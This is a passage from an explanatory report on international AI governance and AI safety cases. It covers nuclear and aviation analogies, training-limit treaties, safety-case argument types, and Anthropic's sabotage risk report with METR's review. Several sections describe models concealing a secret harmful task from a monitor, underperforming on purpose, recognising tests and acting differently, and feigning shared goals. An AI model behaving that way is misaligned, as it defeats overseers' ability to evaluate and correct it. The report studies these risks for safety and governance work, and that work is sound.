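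The plan's main attraction is that it audits regulators, which governments might accept even if they would refuse foreign inspectors in a company's data centre. Ho and colleagues add that many countries follow the rules of the Financial Action Task Force, which monitors national controls on money laundering, without being full members.

The trade sanction is harder to transfer to AI. A Thai airliner lands at a known airport with its registration painted on the side, but a customs officer cannot tell from a car or a medicine whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design it. Software delivered over the internet does not pass through customs. The import ban would therefore have to rely on declarations by companies. The sanction might have its strongest effect through limits on chip exports, since chips are physical and few companies make the best ones.

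The size of the offending country also matters. Japan could turn away Thai flights with little harm to itself. But the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and few governments could manage without products made with American or Chinese AI. If the IAIO refused either country a certificate, the other members might abandon the ban on its products before it changed its law. Aviation standards also drew on decades of accident investigations, whereas nobody yet knows what a regulator must check to be confident in a frontier model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance (2026)* describes the aviation and maritime organisations with approval but concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate an existing institution.

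### Nuclear safeguards and an "IAEA for AI"

The IAEA began work in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure that its help did not serve military purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 greatly enlarged the second task. The treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and accept checks on that declaration, called safeguards, by IAEA inspectors.

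Inspectors treat a nuclear plant rather as an auditor treats a warehouse. They compare the material that should be present with the material they can measure, using the formula

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and ends with 514 kg, 6 kg are unaccounted for. This is slightly less than 8 kg, which the IAEA uses as the approximate amount from which a state could make a first bomb. Inspectors also seal containers and install cameras so that they don't have to reweigh everything at each visit. The method is less reliable at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kg, ten times the IAEA's figure.

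If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act. Inspectors also depend on states to show them the right places. In 1991 they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year and tested a bomb in 2006.

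In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The body they proposed would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computation, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies deployed their systems. Belfield (2024) worked out a more detailed version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

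In Belfield's scheme, a developer would notify its government before a frontier training run and might have to submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe. In time, the regulator would have to approve the run in advance. The developer would also protect its models against spies and let outside bodies test them during training. Governments would operate these national regimes and audit data centres. An International AI Agency would harmonise the regimes, develop safeguards and monitor compliance. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of the most advanced chips to any country without a certified regime.

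Belfield cites the structure of the supply chain to support the comparison. Each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have between one and three. He also expects frontier training to stay enormously expensive, with a run in 2030 using up to 2 × 10^29 FLOP and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Such a project would be difficult to hide. He concedes that the scheme would make much less sense if developers found ways to train comparable models with far less computation or to spread the work over many small sites.

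Accounting for computation would have the same problem as accounting for plutonium. At the speed the *Thomson* report gives for B200 chips, a data centre with 100,000 of them would perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A 1 per cent error in its accounts would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Inspectors would have to track almost every hour of every chip to rule out a secret training run on that scale.

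*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found heavy criticism of the "IAEA for AI" idea. Private companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI changes faster than an international agency can write rules. Governments share no view of the danger like the one they had after Hiroshima. The most damaging objection is that a trained model consists of numbers that anyone can copy. Inspectors can detect stolen plutonium because it is missing from the inventory, but copying a model leaves the original in place, and counting chips will not reveal the theft.

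Some researchers think verification is still feasible. Hatz cites Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and concluded that governments could make the problem manageable if they focused on chips and developed the methods early. This is plausible for training new models, but it does not address a model that has already leaked, so Belfield would also require much stronger security before training starts.

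Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious ideas respectable and shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An AI treaty that froze the current ranking of countries could meet the same response. Hatz makes a good case for studying nuclear history, but that case lends little support to founding an agency modeled on the IAEA, and much of the literature she reviews advises against a direct copy.

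The IAEA's obligatory safeguards fall on countries without nuclear weapons. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites that they offer, and the IAEA has no right to enter their weapons laboratories. The counterparts of those laboratories in AI are the leading developers, which an AI agency would most need to inspect. Safeguards also have a narrower purpose than a safety case. They establish whether anyone has diverted material, while national regulators decide whether a reactor is safe to run. The IAEA publishes safety standards and sends review teams on request, but it does not license reactors.

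### Treaties that would limit training

Other authors went further and drafted treaties that would restrict training itself. Scholefield and colleagues compare the amounts of training compute at which the restrictions would begin. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposed 10^25 FLOP. The author Tolga Bilge chose 10^23 in his draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, and Miotti and Wasil chose 10^21. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 and GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page, at 2 × 10^21. Miotti and Wasil's rules would therefore have covered even GPT-2.

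Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above his threshold, and would ban everyone, including the laboratory, from training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than was used to train GPT-4. In a separate paper, Miotti and Wasil would reserve all training above 10^24 FLOP for a "Multinational AGI Consortium". Developers would have to stay below the limits, governments would enforce them, and the international body would both police the rules and run the only laboratory allowed to exceed the lower limit. The body would therefore judge the safety of its own work. Offshore oil regulators in Britain and the United States once faced a milder form of this conflict.

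These drafts set low thresholds partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. But a low threshold covers far more companies and universities, so inspectors would have many more sites to watch, and regulators would lose the advantage of overseeing only a handful of very large projects.

Sceptics such as Klein and Patrick expect no such treaty soon, because the United States and China are rivals and ratification is laborious. For now, they would rely on overlapping initiatives in which different groups of countries adopt declarations and voluntary standards. These initiatives are easier to start than a treaty, and some voluntary standards do become law, but none of the initiatives could stop a developer that decided to go ahead.

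### International oversight of national safety cases

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing under the name International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they agreed on abilities that no AI system should have or use, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power and deceiving its creators. They met again in Venice in September to work out how to enforce these limits. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

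The result was IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Its signatories wanted developers to demonstrate to their own national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. A model with modest abilities would need only limited testing, but once a model passed an early-warning threshold, the developer would have to submit a safety case with a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community. The developer would also monitor the model after release and shut it down if it operated outside the conditions the case assumed.

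States would require regular tests and independent audits, and could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. An international body would first bring the national authorities together and ensure that each country had minimum emergency measures, such as a register of models. Later it could set standards for the national regimes and verify that governments enforced them. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the version published in Noema, suggests making market access conditional on compliance.

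The Venice scientists in effect combined two of the older designs. A national authority would judge each safety case, as HSE does for oil platforms, and an international body would check the authorities, as ICAO does in aviation. This addresses a weakness of purely national regimes, in which a government that wants its companies to win has a motive to accept poor safety cases. But it shares aviation's difficulty with large countries, since an American or Chinese authority that approved a model without proper scrutiny would have little to fear from losing a smaller market.

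The demand for numbers is also hard to meet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why. Quantitative risk assessment works in nuclear power and aerospace because engineers can list the ways a system might fail, as the American Reactor Safety Study did for nuclear meltdowns in 1975. Nobody can draw up a complete list for a frontier model, because it can perform an open-ended range of tasks in settings its developer never considered. A developer could still put a probability in its safety case, but the number would rest largely on expert judgement, so whether it convinced the scientific community would depend on which scientists the authority asked.

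The red lines themselves attracted wider support. In September 2025 campaigners, including the non-profit The Future Society (2026), presented a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 and left negotiators to design the enforcement.

Scholefield and colleagues proposed one such design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would regulate every model above a compute threshold, whether civilian or military. They consider it effective only if both the United States and China join. National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, would set and revise the threshold. The treaty would make no exception for an international laboratory, which avoids the conflict of interest in the drafts by Bilge and by Miotti and Wasil.

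A developer above the threshold would face three kinds of audit. Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private firms could examine the company's information security and risk management, including whether staff take safety seriously. The institutes might also demand a safety case showing that risks stayed below set numerical levels. The proposal cites nuclear power, where the American regulator's goal is less than one chance in 10,000 a year that a reactor core suffers damage. Jackson and colleagues' objection also applies to this requirement.

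Governments would make cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computation each one used. They would track chip sales, use satellites and power consumption data to look for undeclared data centres, and enforce any pause in development. An international institution might carry out inspections, either routinely or at short notice when one country suspected another. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed these short-notice inspections, called challenge inspections, since 1997, but no government had asked for one by 2025. Accusing another state is a serious diplomatic step, and the accuser loses credibility if the inspectors find nothing.

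The treaty leaves most of the judging to the safety institutes, which were not set up as regulators. AISI has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. For security reasons, an institute may also be able to examine a model's most sensitive parts only if the model was developed in its own country. American officials would then have to trust a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues see mutual recognition of results as necessary, but the joint tests they cite as a precedent involved Britain and the United States, which have shared intelligence for decades.

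The draft is also unclear about the burden of proof. It states that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But it also provides for a pause if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. Testers often can neither demonstrate a dangerous ability nor rule it out, and the draft does not specify whether the developer could continue training in that case.

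## Safety cases adapted to AI models, 2024 to 2026

The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 wanted developers to submit safety cases for their most capable models, but no developer had yet published one. The offshore method did not transfer directly to AI, because it relies on knowing what each part of a system does and how often it fails. A frontier model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by automated training, and its developer cannot say what most of them do. Researchers had to find other grounds for arguing that a model was safe.

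### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments into four groups, and much of the later research uses this scheme. The paper illustrates them with the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby who cannot walk (inability), if he is in jail (control), if he is someone who does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a dependable security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

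A developer that makes an inability argument claims that its model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction. First, a red team, a group of people who think like attackers, lists the ways users or the model itself might cause the harm. Testing directly whether a model can produce a biological weapon would be dangerous, so the red team designs proxy tasks. These are harmless exercises that any model with the dangerous ability could complete, such as answering questions about how such weapons are developed.

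The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. If testers show a model how people solve a task and it still cannot solve similar ones, it probably lacks the ability. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden abilities, that the model will not gain the ability after release, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers would be.

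Fine-tuning can fail even when a model is capable of the task. There may be too few examples, or the model may be able to solve the task by a method the examples don't show. The red team will also miss some strategies. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of each task. If a model can complete only the easiest version of a hacking exercise, better prompts and tools are unlikely to make it dangerous within a few months.

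In a control argument, the developer concedes that the model may be able to cause harm and argues that monitoring, isolation or limits on access will prevent it. The developer must also protect the model against theft, because a stolen copy would run without those safeguards. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could do harm but reliably will not. This is difficult to support, because a rare input that no tester tried might trigger bad behaviour, or the model might behave well only until it has a good opportunity to do otherwise. A deference argument would let a developer rely on an AI adviser's judgment, once somebody had shown that the adviser was honest and judged safety at least as well as people do.

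Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong and practical for weak models but of little use for powerful ones. They reason that a system able to do half of an economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities. In March 2024 they could still write that existing systems seemed utterly incapable of causing a catastrophe. In 2025 several developers added precautionary safeguards, which moved those developers towards control arguments. Researchers understand the evidence for control much less well than the evidence for inability.

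### From an argument to a document

Buhl and colleagues set out what a safety case should contain. It needs a scope, which identifies the model, its safeguards, the people who will have access and the changes that would make the case invalid. It also needs objectives, such as a maximum yearly risk or a comparison with something familiar. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, often try to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The arguments and evidence then have to show that the model meets the objectives within that scope.

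A safety case for a chatbot has an unusually wide scope because millions of people can use the chatbot for any purpose. A developer could make the argument easier by writing a case for one application at a time, but would then have to stop customers from using the model for anything else.

In a safety case, a developer also has to justify what its own safety framework requires, as well as show that it followed the framework. For example, if a framework requires extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a weapon, the developer has to explain why a model just below that line is safe enough without them.

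Inside a company, one team could write the case and another review it before senior managers decide. Buhl and colleagues think regulators and courts could use safety cases too. A regulator could collect them to learn how the leading companies manage risk, without having any power to block a release, or it could require approval in advance, as HSE does offshore. A court could examine the case after an accident to decide whether the developer had been negligent.

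Both works are now starting points. They deal mainly with whether to release a finished model. OpenAI's guidelines for training widened that focus in 2026. Researchers at AISI and elsewhere have since drafted control arguments and arguments about models that secretly pursue their own goals. The field is still young, and Feakins and colleagues note that none of the AI safety-case research they list had been formally peer reviewed.

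### A worked example on cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It provides the claims and the kinds of evidence, and a developer would fill in its own results. Each broad claim is divided into narrower ones until they are specific enough for evidence to settle. A doubt that could overturn a claim is called a defeater.

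The top claim is that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues deliberately give no number for "unacceptable". They think nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably, and that a figure would make the tests look more rigorous than they are. They disagree here with the Venice scientists, who wanted a quantitative analysis.

The developer then divides attacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones. For conventional attacks, it draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with some technical background but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The AI model is dangerous if it raises this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

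The developer must test at least the easiest harmful attacks, on the assumption that a model that cannot help with those will not help with harder ones. That inference is weaker for AI than for people, because models sometimes solve hard problems and fail easy ones. Another defeater is that governments do not publish every attack method they know about, so the developer's list may be incomplete. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking national cybersecurity authorities to help.

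The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. A computer can score them, since the solver either finds the string or does not. One set of tasks covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how people of different skill levels perform without the model.

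Suppose, with invented figures, that non-experts using only an internet search solve 10 tasks out of 100 and apprentices solve 40. The developer sets its limit at 30 to leave a margin. Non-experts who work with the model solve 22, and an automated agent built on the model solves 25. Both results are below the limit, so they support the claim that the model cannot raise a non-expert's performance to an apprentice's level.

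This step could fail for several reasons. A developer that wants to release its product has a motive to choose tasks the model does badly. The volunteers may be less determined than real criminals. Scores on separate tasks may not show what an attacker could do by combining abilities. An outside expert can check the choice of tasks, but it is harder to make volunteers as determined as criminals would be.

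The results are also weak evidence unless the testers got the best performance out of the model. They should try many prompts, give it tools such as a web browser, fine-tune it and continue until further effort brings almost no improvement. An independent reviewer should read the records of individual runs. Even then, a foreign government with a private collection of software flaws might use it to train the model further than the testers could. The model might also underperform on purpose. Goemans and colleagues answer that a cautious limit allows for some hidden ability, and that fine-tuning should expose a model that is holding back. In 2024 they still regarded deliberate underperformance as hypothetical.

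A safety case has to treat novel attacks separately because developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined. The developer instead promises to watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case when one appears and take the model offline if necessary. But the damage could spread faster than the developer reacts, and the developer would lose money by taking the model offline. If it has published the model for download, it cannot withdraw the copies people already have.

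This is the weakest part of the template, because the claim is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, while monitoring can only limit the harm once an attack has begun. Feakins and colleagues also object that the template attaches evidence directly to this claim without an argument to connect them. The template as a whole also suits the models of its time. The strongest models of 2026 would score well above an apprentice, so their developers would need a control argument instead.

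### How much confidence a safety case deserves

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and they suggest that later work should attach probabilities. The effect is sobering. Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each of five claims: the list of attacks is complete, the proxy tasks are realistic, the limit is in the right place, the testers brought out the model's full ability, and the company would stop a novel attack in time. These figures are invented. If the claims are independent, the reviewer's confidence that all five hold is

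0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

A more cautious method adds up the doubts. If there is a 5 per cent doubt about each of five claims, the doubts total 25 per cent, which leaves at least 75 per cent confidence that all five are true, however the claims are related. That confidence cannot exceed 95 per cent.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to the part of the cyber template that deals with novel attacks. In that part, the developer claims that it could detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven components, and a reviewer would have to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each to be 95 per cent confident in the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such certainty about future events, and the seven components are only a small part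 of the full case.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if the components succeed or fail independently. In this example they probably don't, since the same staff and budget may support the monitoring, the revision of the case and the shutdown. When failures tend to occur together, the chance that every claim holds is higher than the product of the figures.

The error is more dangerous when a developer uses several tests to support a single claim, because it then understates the risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of three tests has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But suppose each 10 per cent includes the same 5 per cent chance that the model recognises all three tests and hides the ability. The chance that all three miss it is then at least 5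 per cent, about fifty times higher. An additional test helps most when it works differently from the others.

The arithmetic also gives a thorough safety case a lower score than one that leaves its assumptions unstated, because every claim a developer writes down adds some doubt. Reviewers can adjust the score by hand, but that brings back the subjective judgement that the numbers were supposed to limit. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, advise caution with the absolute figures and recommend them mainly for less critical systems.

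Confidence in the argument matters even more when the claimed risk is tiny. Buhl and colleagues sketched a case in which the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in ten million. Suppose the argument has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the yearly risk would then be one in a thousand. Those assumptions alone imply a yearly risk of 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, which is 500 times the claimed maximum. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on whether the argument could be wrong than on the figure in its conclusion.

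Someone also has to estimate the probabilities used in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models in place of experts in the Delphi method, in which participants make estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. This makes the exercise easy to repeat and leaves a full record. But models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent specialists.

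The numbers are more useful for deciding what to investigate. With illustrative inputs, confidence in the seven-day claim started at 0.17. Settling a doubt about the monitoring raised it to 0.25, while settling a doubt about the shutdown raised it only to 0.20. If both would take the same effort, the developer should investigate the monitoring first.

### Anthropic's pilot report and METR's review

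*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, is close to a safety case for a model already on sale. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues describe it as practice for obligations that Anthropic, the model's developer, might later have under its own safety framework. The report covers Claude Opus 4, released that May, and the similar Claude Opus 4.1. It deals with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, and not with misuse by criminals.

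The argument mixes several of the types that Clymer and colleagues describe. Anthropic (2025) made two inability claims, that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work and that it could not reliably conceal what it was doing during such tasks. The company also made a trustworthiness claim, that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, and relied on monitoring for some control.

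In one experiment on concealment, researchers gave Opus 4 an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and it had to complete both without alerting a monitor. When the model could reason in writing before acting, it kept mentioning the harmful task and was easy to catch. Anthropic acknowledged it was not highly confident that its testers had drawn out the model's best performance.

The company then examined nine pathways to catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It was least able to rule out that the model would leak company secrets, which was the pathway furthest from direct catastrophic harm. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because its staff did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on one.

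Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, to review the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the evidence the reviewers received, including the unredacted report, an internal critique and samples of test data. The reviewers also interviewed employees and asked whether anyone had made a whistleblowing complaint about the report or the evidence behind it. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report and METR added some new points, the final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones.

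METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had been too confident about concealment. Opus 4 might act on bad goals without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic's training had probably also discouraged the model from revealing harmful thoughts in its written reasoning, which would make that reasoning a less reliable guide. METR still considered hidden goals unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

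The reviewers also checked the passages Anthropic removed from the public version. They confirmed that the company had marked every deletion, and they found the deletions justified on balance. This partly answers the complaint that outsiders cannot check a secret safety case, because a reviewer who has seen the whole document can at least tell the public what kind of material is missing.

METR did much of what HSE's specialists did when they sent issue notes to oil companies but, unlike HSE, it could not reject the case. Opus 4 had already been on sale for five months. No decision depended on the outcome either, because Anthropic had determined that the model fell below the threshold at which its policy would require such an argument.

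### Objections and replies

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic saw this in the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 during the later stages of METR's review, and excluded both from the report's conclusions. If a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, its behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Anthropic argued that, to hide its motives this way, Opus 4 would have had to notice the tests without writing this down, and then show almost no sign of its motives in all the other settings where the company watched it. METR accepted that Opus 4 would find it hard to hide a complicated plan, but did not think this was true of a simple thought such as "this is a test".

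The defence will also weaken as models improve. Anthropic expected that its models might fairly soon be able to subvert many of the assessments it had used. Researchers hope eventually to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, but Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that even developers did not understand them well enough to do this.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that the core difficulty for AI safety cases may be knowing whether the analysis is complete. Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist of common errors, which prompts the developer, for example, to look for threats missing from the literature. The checklist can widen the search, but it doesn't show that the search is complete. Monitoring after release is the usual fallback, but the developer has to know roughly what to look for. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the system is resilient enough to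 withstand unforeseen harm. For cyberattacks, much of that resilience would depend on hospitals, banks and power companies that the developer does not control.

Clymer and colleagues also propose paying outside experts to write a "risk case" against the system, with evaluators hearing both sides as in a trial. Haddon-Cave had intended risk cases to replace safety cases. Used alongside safety cases, they would give the outside experts a professional reason to look for what the developer had missed.

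Safety cases for AI also go out of date quickly. Anthropic stopped gathering evidence for its pilot on 20 August 2025 and published on 28 October. By then it had released two newer models that the report did not cover. An oil company, by comparison, has five years between full reviews. Developers can reduce the problem by stating in advance which later models an argument will cover, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.1. This works for small upgrades. A model with clearly greater abilities needs a new argument, and the developer will be under pressure to finish it before the planned release.

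The oldest objection is that the company writes the argument for its own product. Leveson's warning about confirmation bias applies especially when a release may be worth billions of dollars. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing safety cases damages a developer's judgement and that the developer should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, gathered throughout development.

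METR's review supports both sides. Outsiders noticed that Anthropic had overstated one of its claims. But METR relied on documents supplied by Anthropic and answers from its employees, and had no on-site inspectors. A company that wanted to mislead its reviewers could have withheld the worst results.

### Rebuilding the argument around hazards

Feakins and colleagues would start from hazardous events, meaning events that can cause harm, rather than from tests of a finished model. They would record what the developer did about each event throughout the model's life. In their example, the hazardous events are the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the model pretending to share its developer's goals while pursuing different ones.

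For weapons, the analysis begins with the training text, where the model learned the dangerous facts. The developer tries to filter these facts out, but there is too much text to do so perfectly, so it also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because refusals sometimes fail, it adds training that makes the model reason about safety rules before answering. A designated "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for further measures. A hazard log records each danger and the actions taken against it.

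This would correct several faults. The case would no longer rest mainly on tests that the model might recognise, because decisions about training data are themselves evidence. Staff would build the argument as they worked, instead of in the last weeks before a release. It would also be clear who had accepted the remaining risk, which nobody had properly done for the Nimrod.

Under the proposal, a developer still has to test the finished model to learn whether the filtering and refusal training worked. Feakins and colleagues also concede that many quantitative methods from engineering may not suit systems as unpredictable as these.

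They recognise that even a negligible chance of human extinction might count as an infinite risk, and suggest that the ALARP principle eases this problem. It is hard to see how, since no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk. Someone would first have to set a maximum acceptable probability of extinction, as HSE did for deaths at work.

The criticism by Feakins and colleagues is also fairer to some researchers than to others. Clymer and colleagues say they concentrate on deployment, but Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case that the developer begins while designing the model and keeps updating after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the treatment too brief.

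### Voluntary commitments and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Even a good safety case has little effect if the developer can ignore its conclusion. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in those frameworks. When Buhl and colleagues wrote later in 2024, four companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a small company that builds AI for programmers. Each company set its own thresholds, judged its own compliance and faced no penalty under the commitments for breaking them.

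Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and made Risk Reports, which continue the kind of analysis tried in the pilot, a central part of the policy. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this position is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But every leading developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

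Outside review continued with METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the dangers of using AI to carry out AI research. METR (2026) also reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR had to assess the March version before it was published, and promised another review if Anthropic made changes that affected METR's opinion. For this assessment, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

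These reviews can expose a weak argument, but METR has no authority over what Anthropic does next. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could conclude that its safeguards were inadequate, have METR confirm the finding, and continue development because a competitor was close behind.

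## The international scientific panels at work, 2023 to 2026

METR could read the passages that Anthropic cut from its risk reports because Anthropic allowed it to. Two international panels now assess AI for governments, but neither can require a developer to give it such access.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. There it commissioned a report on the state of the science and chose Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who later took part in the Venice meeting, to chair it. His team published an interim version in May 2024, before a second summit in Seoul. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before another summit.

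A small group of writers drafts the chapters from existing research. Senior advisers, outside reviewers and an advisory panel of government-nominated experts comment on the drafts. For the 2025 edition, the nominees came from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The panel can criticise a passage but cannot veto it, because Bengio and the writers have the final say. Governments must approve the IPCC's summary line by line. Bengio's arrangement is faster and prevents diplomats from changing the text, but nominating an adviser doesn't commit a government to any of the findings, so it can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

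The British government pays for the work, and AISI houses the secretariat. AISI also runs some of the tests that the writers cite, so the same institute produces evidence and supports the people who assess it. The writers' control over the text and the number of contributors from outside Britain offer some protection.

Even a yearly edition goes out of date quickly. OpenAI announced results for its o3 model in December 2024, after the writers had finished, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The team therefore published two short "Key Updates" between editions, in October and November 2025. The October update covered advances in reasoning and coding, and the precautionary safeguards that several developers had added that year. The November update covered technical safeguards and companies' safety frameworks. The 2026 edition narrowed its subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of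 AI capabilities and dropped separate chapters on topics such as privacy and copyright.

The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel in 2025 but declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*. Britain, China and the European Union were among the remaining supporters. Backing commits a government to very little, so the American withdrawal did not change the text. But the country with most of the leading developers no longer backed the main assessment of their products.

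### How the UN set up its panel

The UN panel grew out of a different concern, that most of the world had no part in these discussions. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had joined none of the influential international processes on AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body in October 2023. The body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international debate and concluded that governments needed a shared factual basis, according to Minkara (2026). Member states accepted its proposal for a scientific panel in September 2024 and settled the details in August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote.

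The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may add shorter briefs on particular themes. The report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

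The Secretary-General recommends 40 people from an open call, weighing expertise, discipline, region and gender, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution has no rules on who reviews these disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member with a conflict must step aside.

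Military AI is outside the panel's remit. The resolution gives the panel no dedicated budget, so it relies on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, and the UN must make the donations public. Fudan University lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation, as donors to the first report. The panel's future is not guaranteed, because the Assembly may reconsider its terms when it reviews UN digital policy at the session that begins in September 2027.

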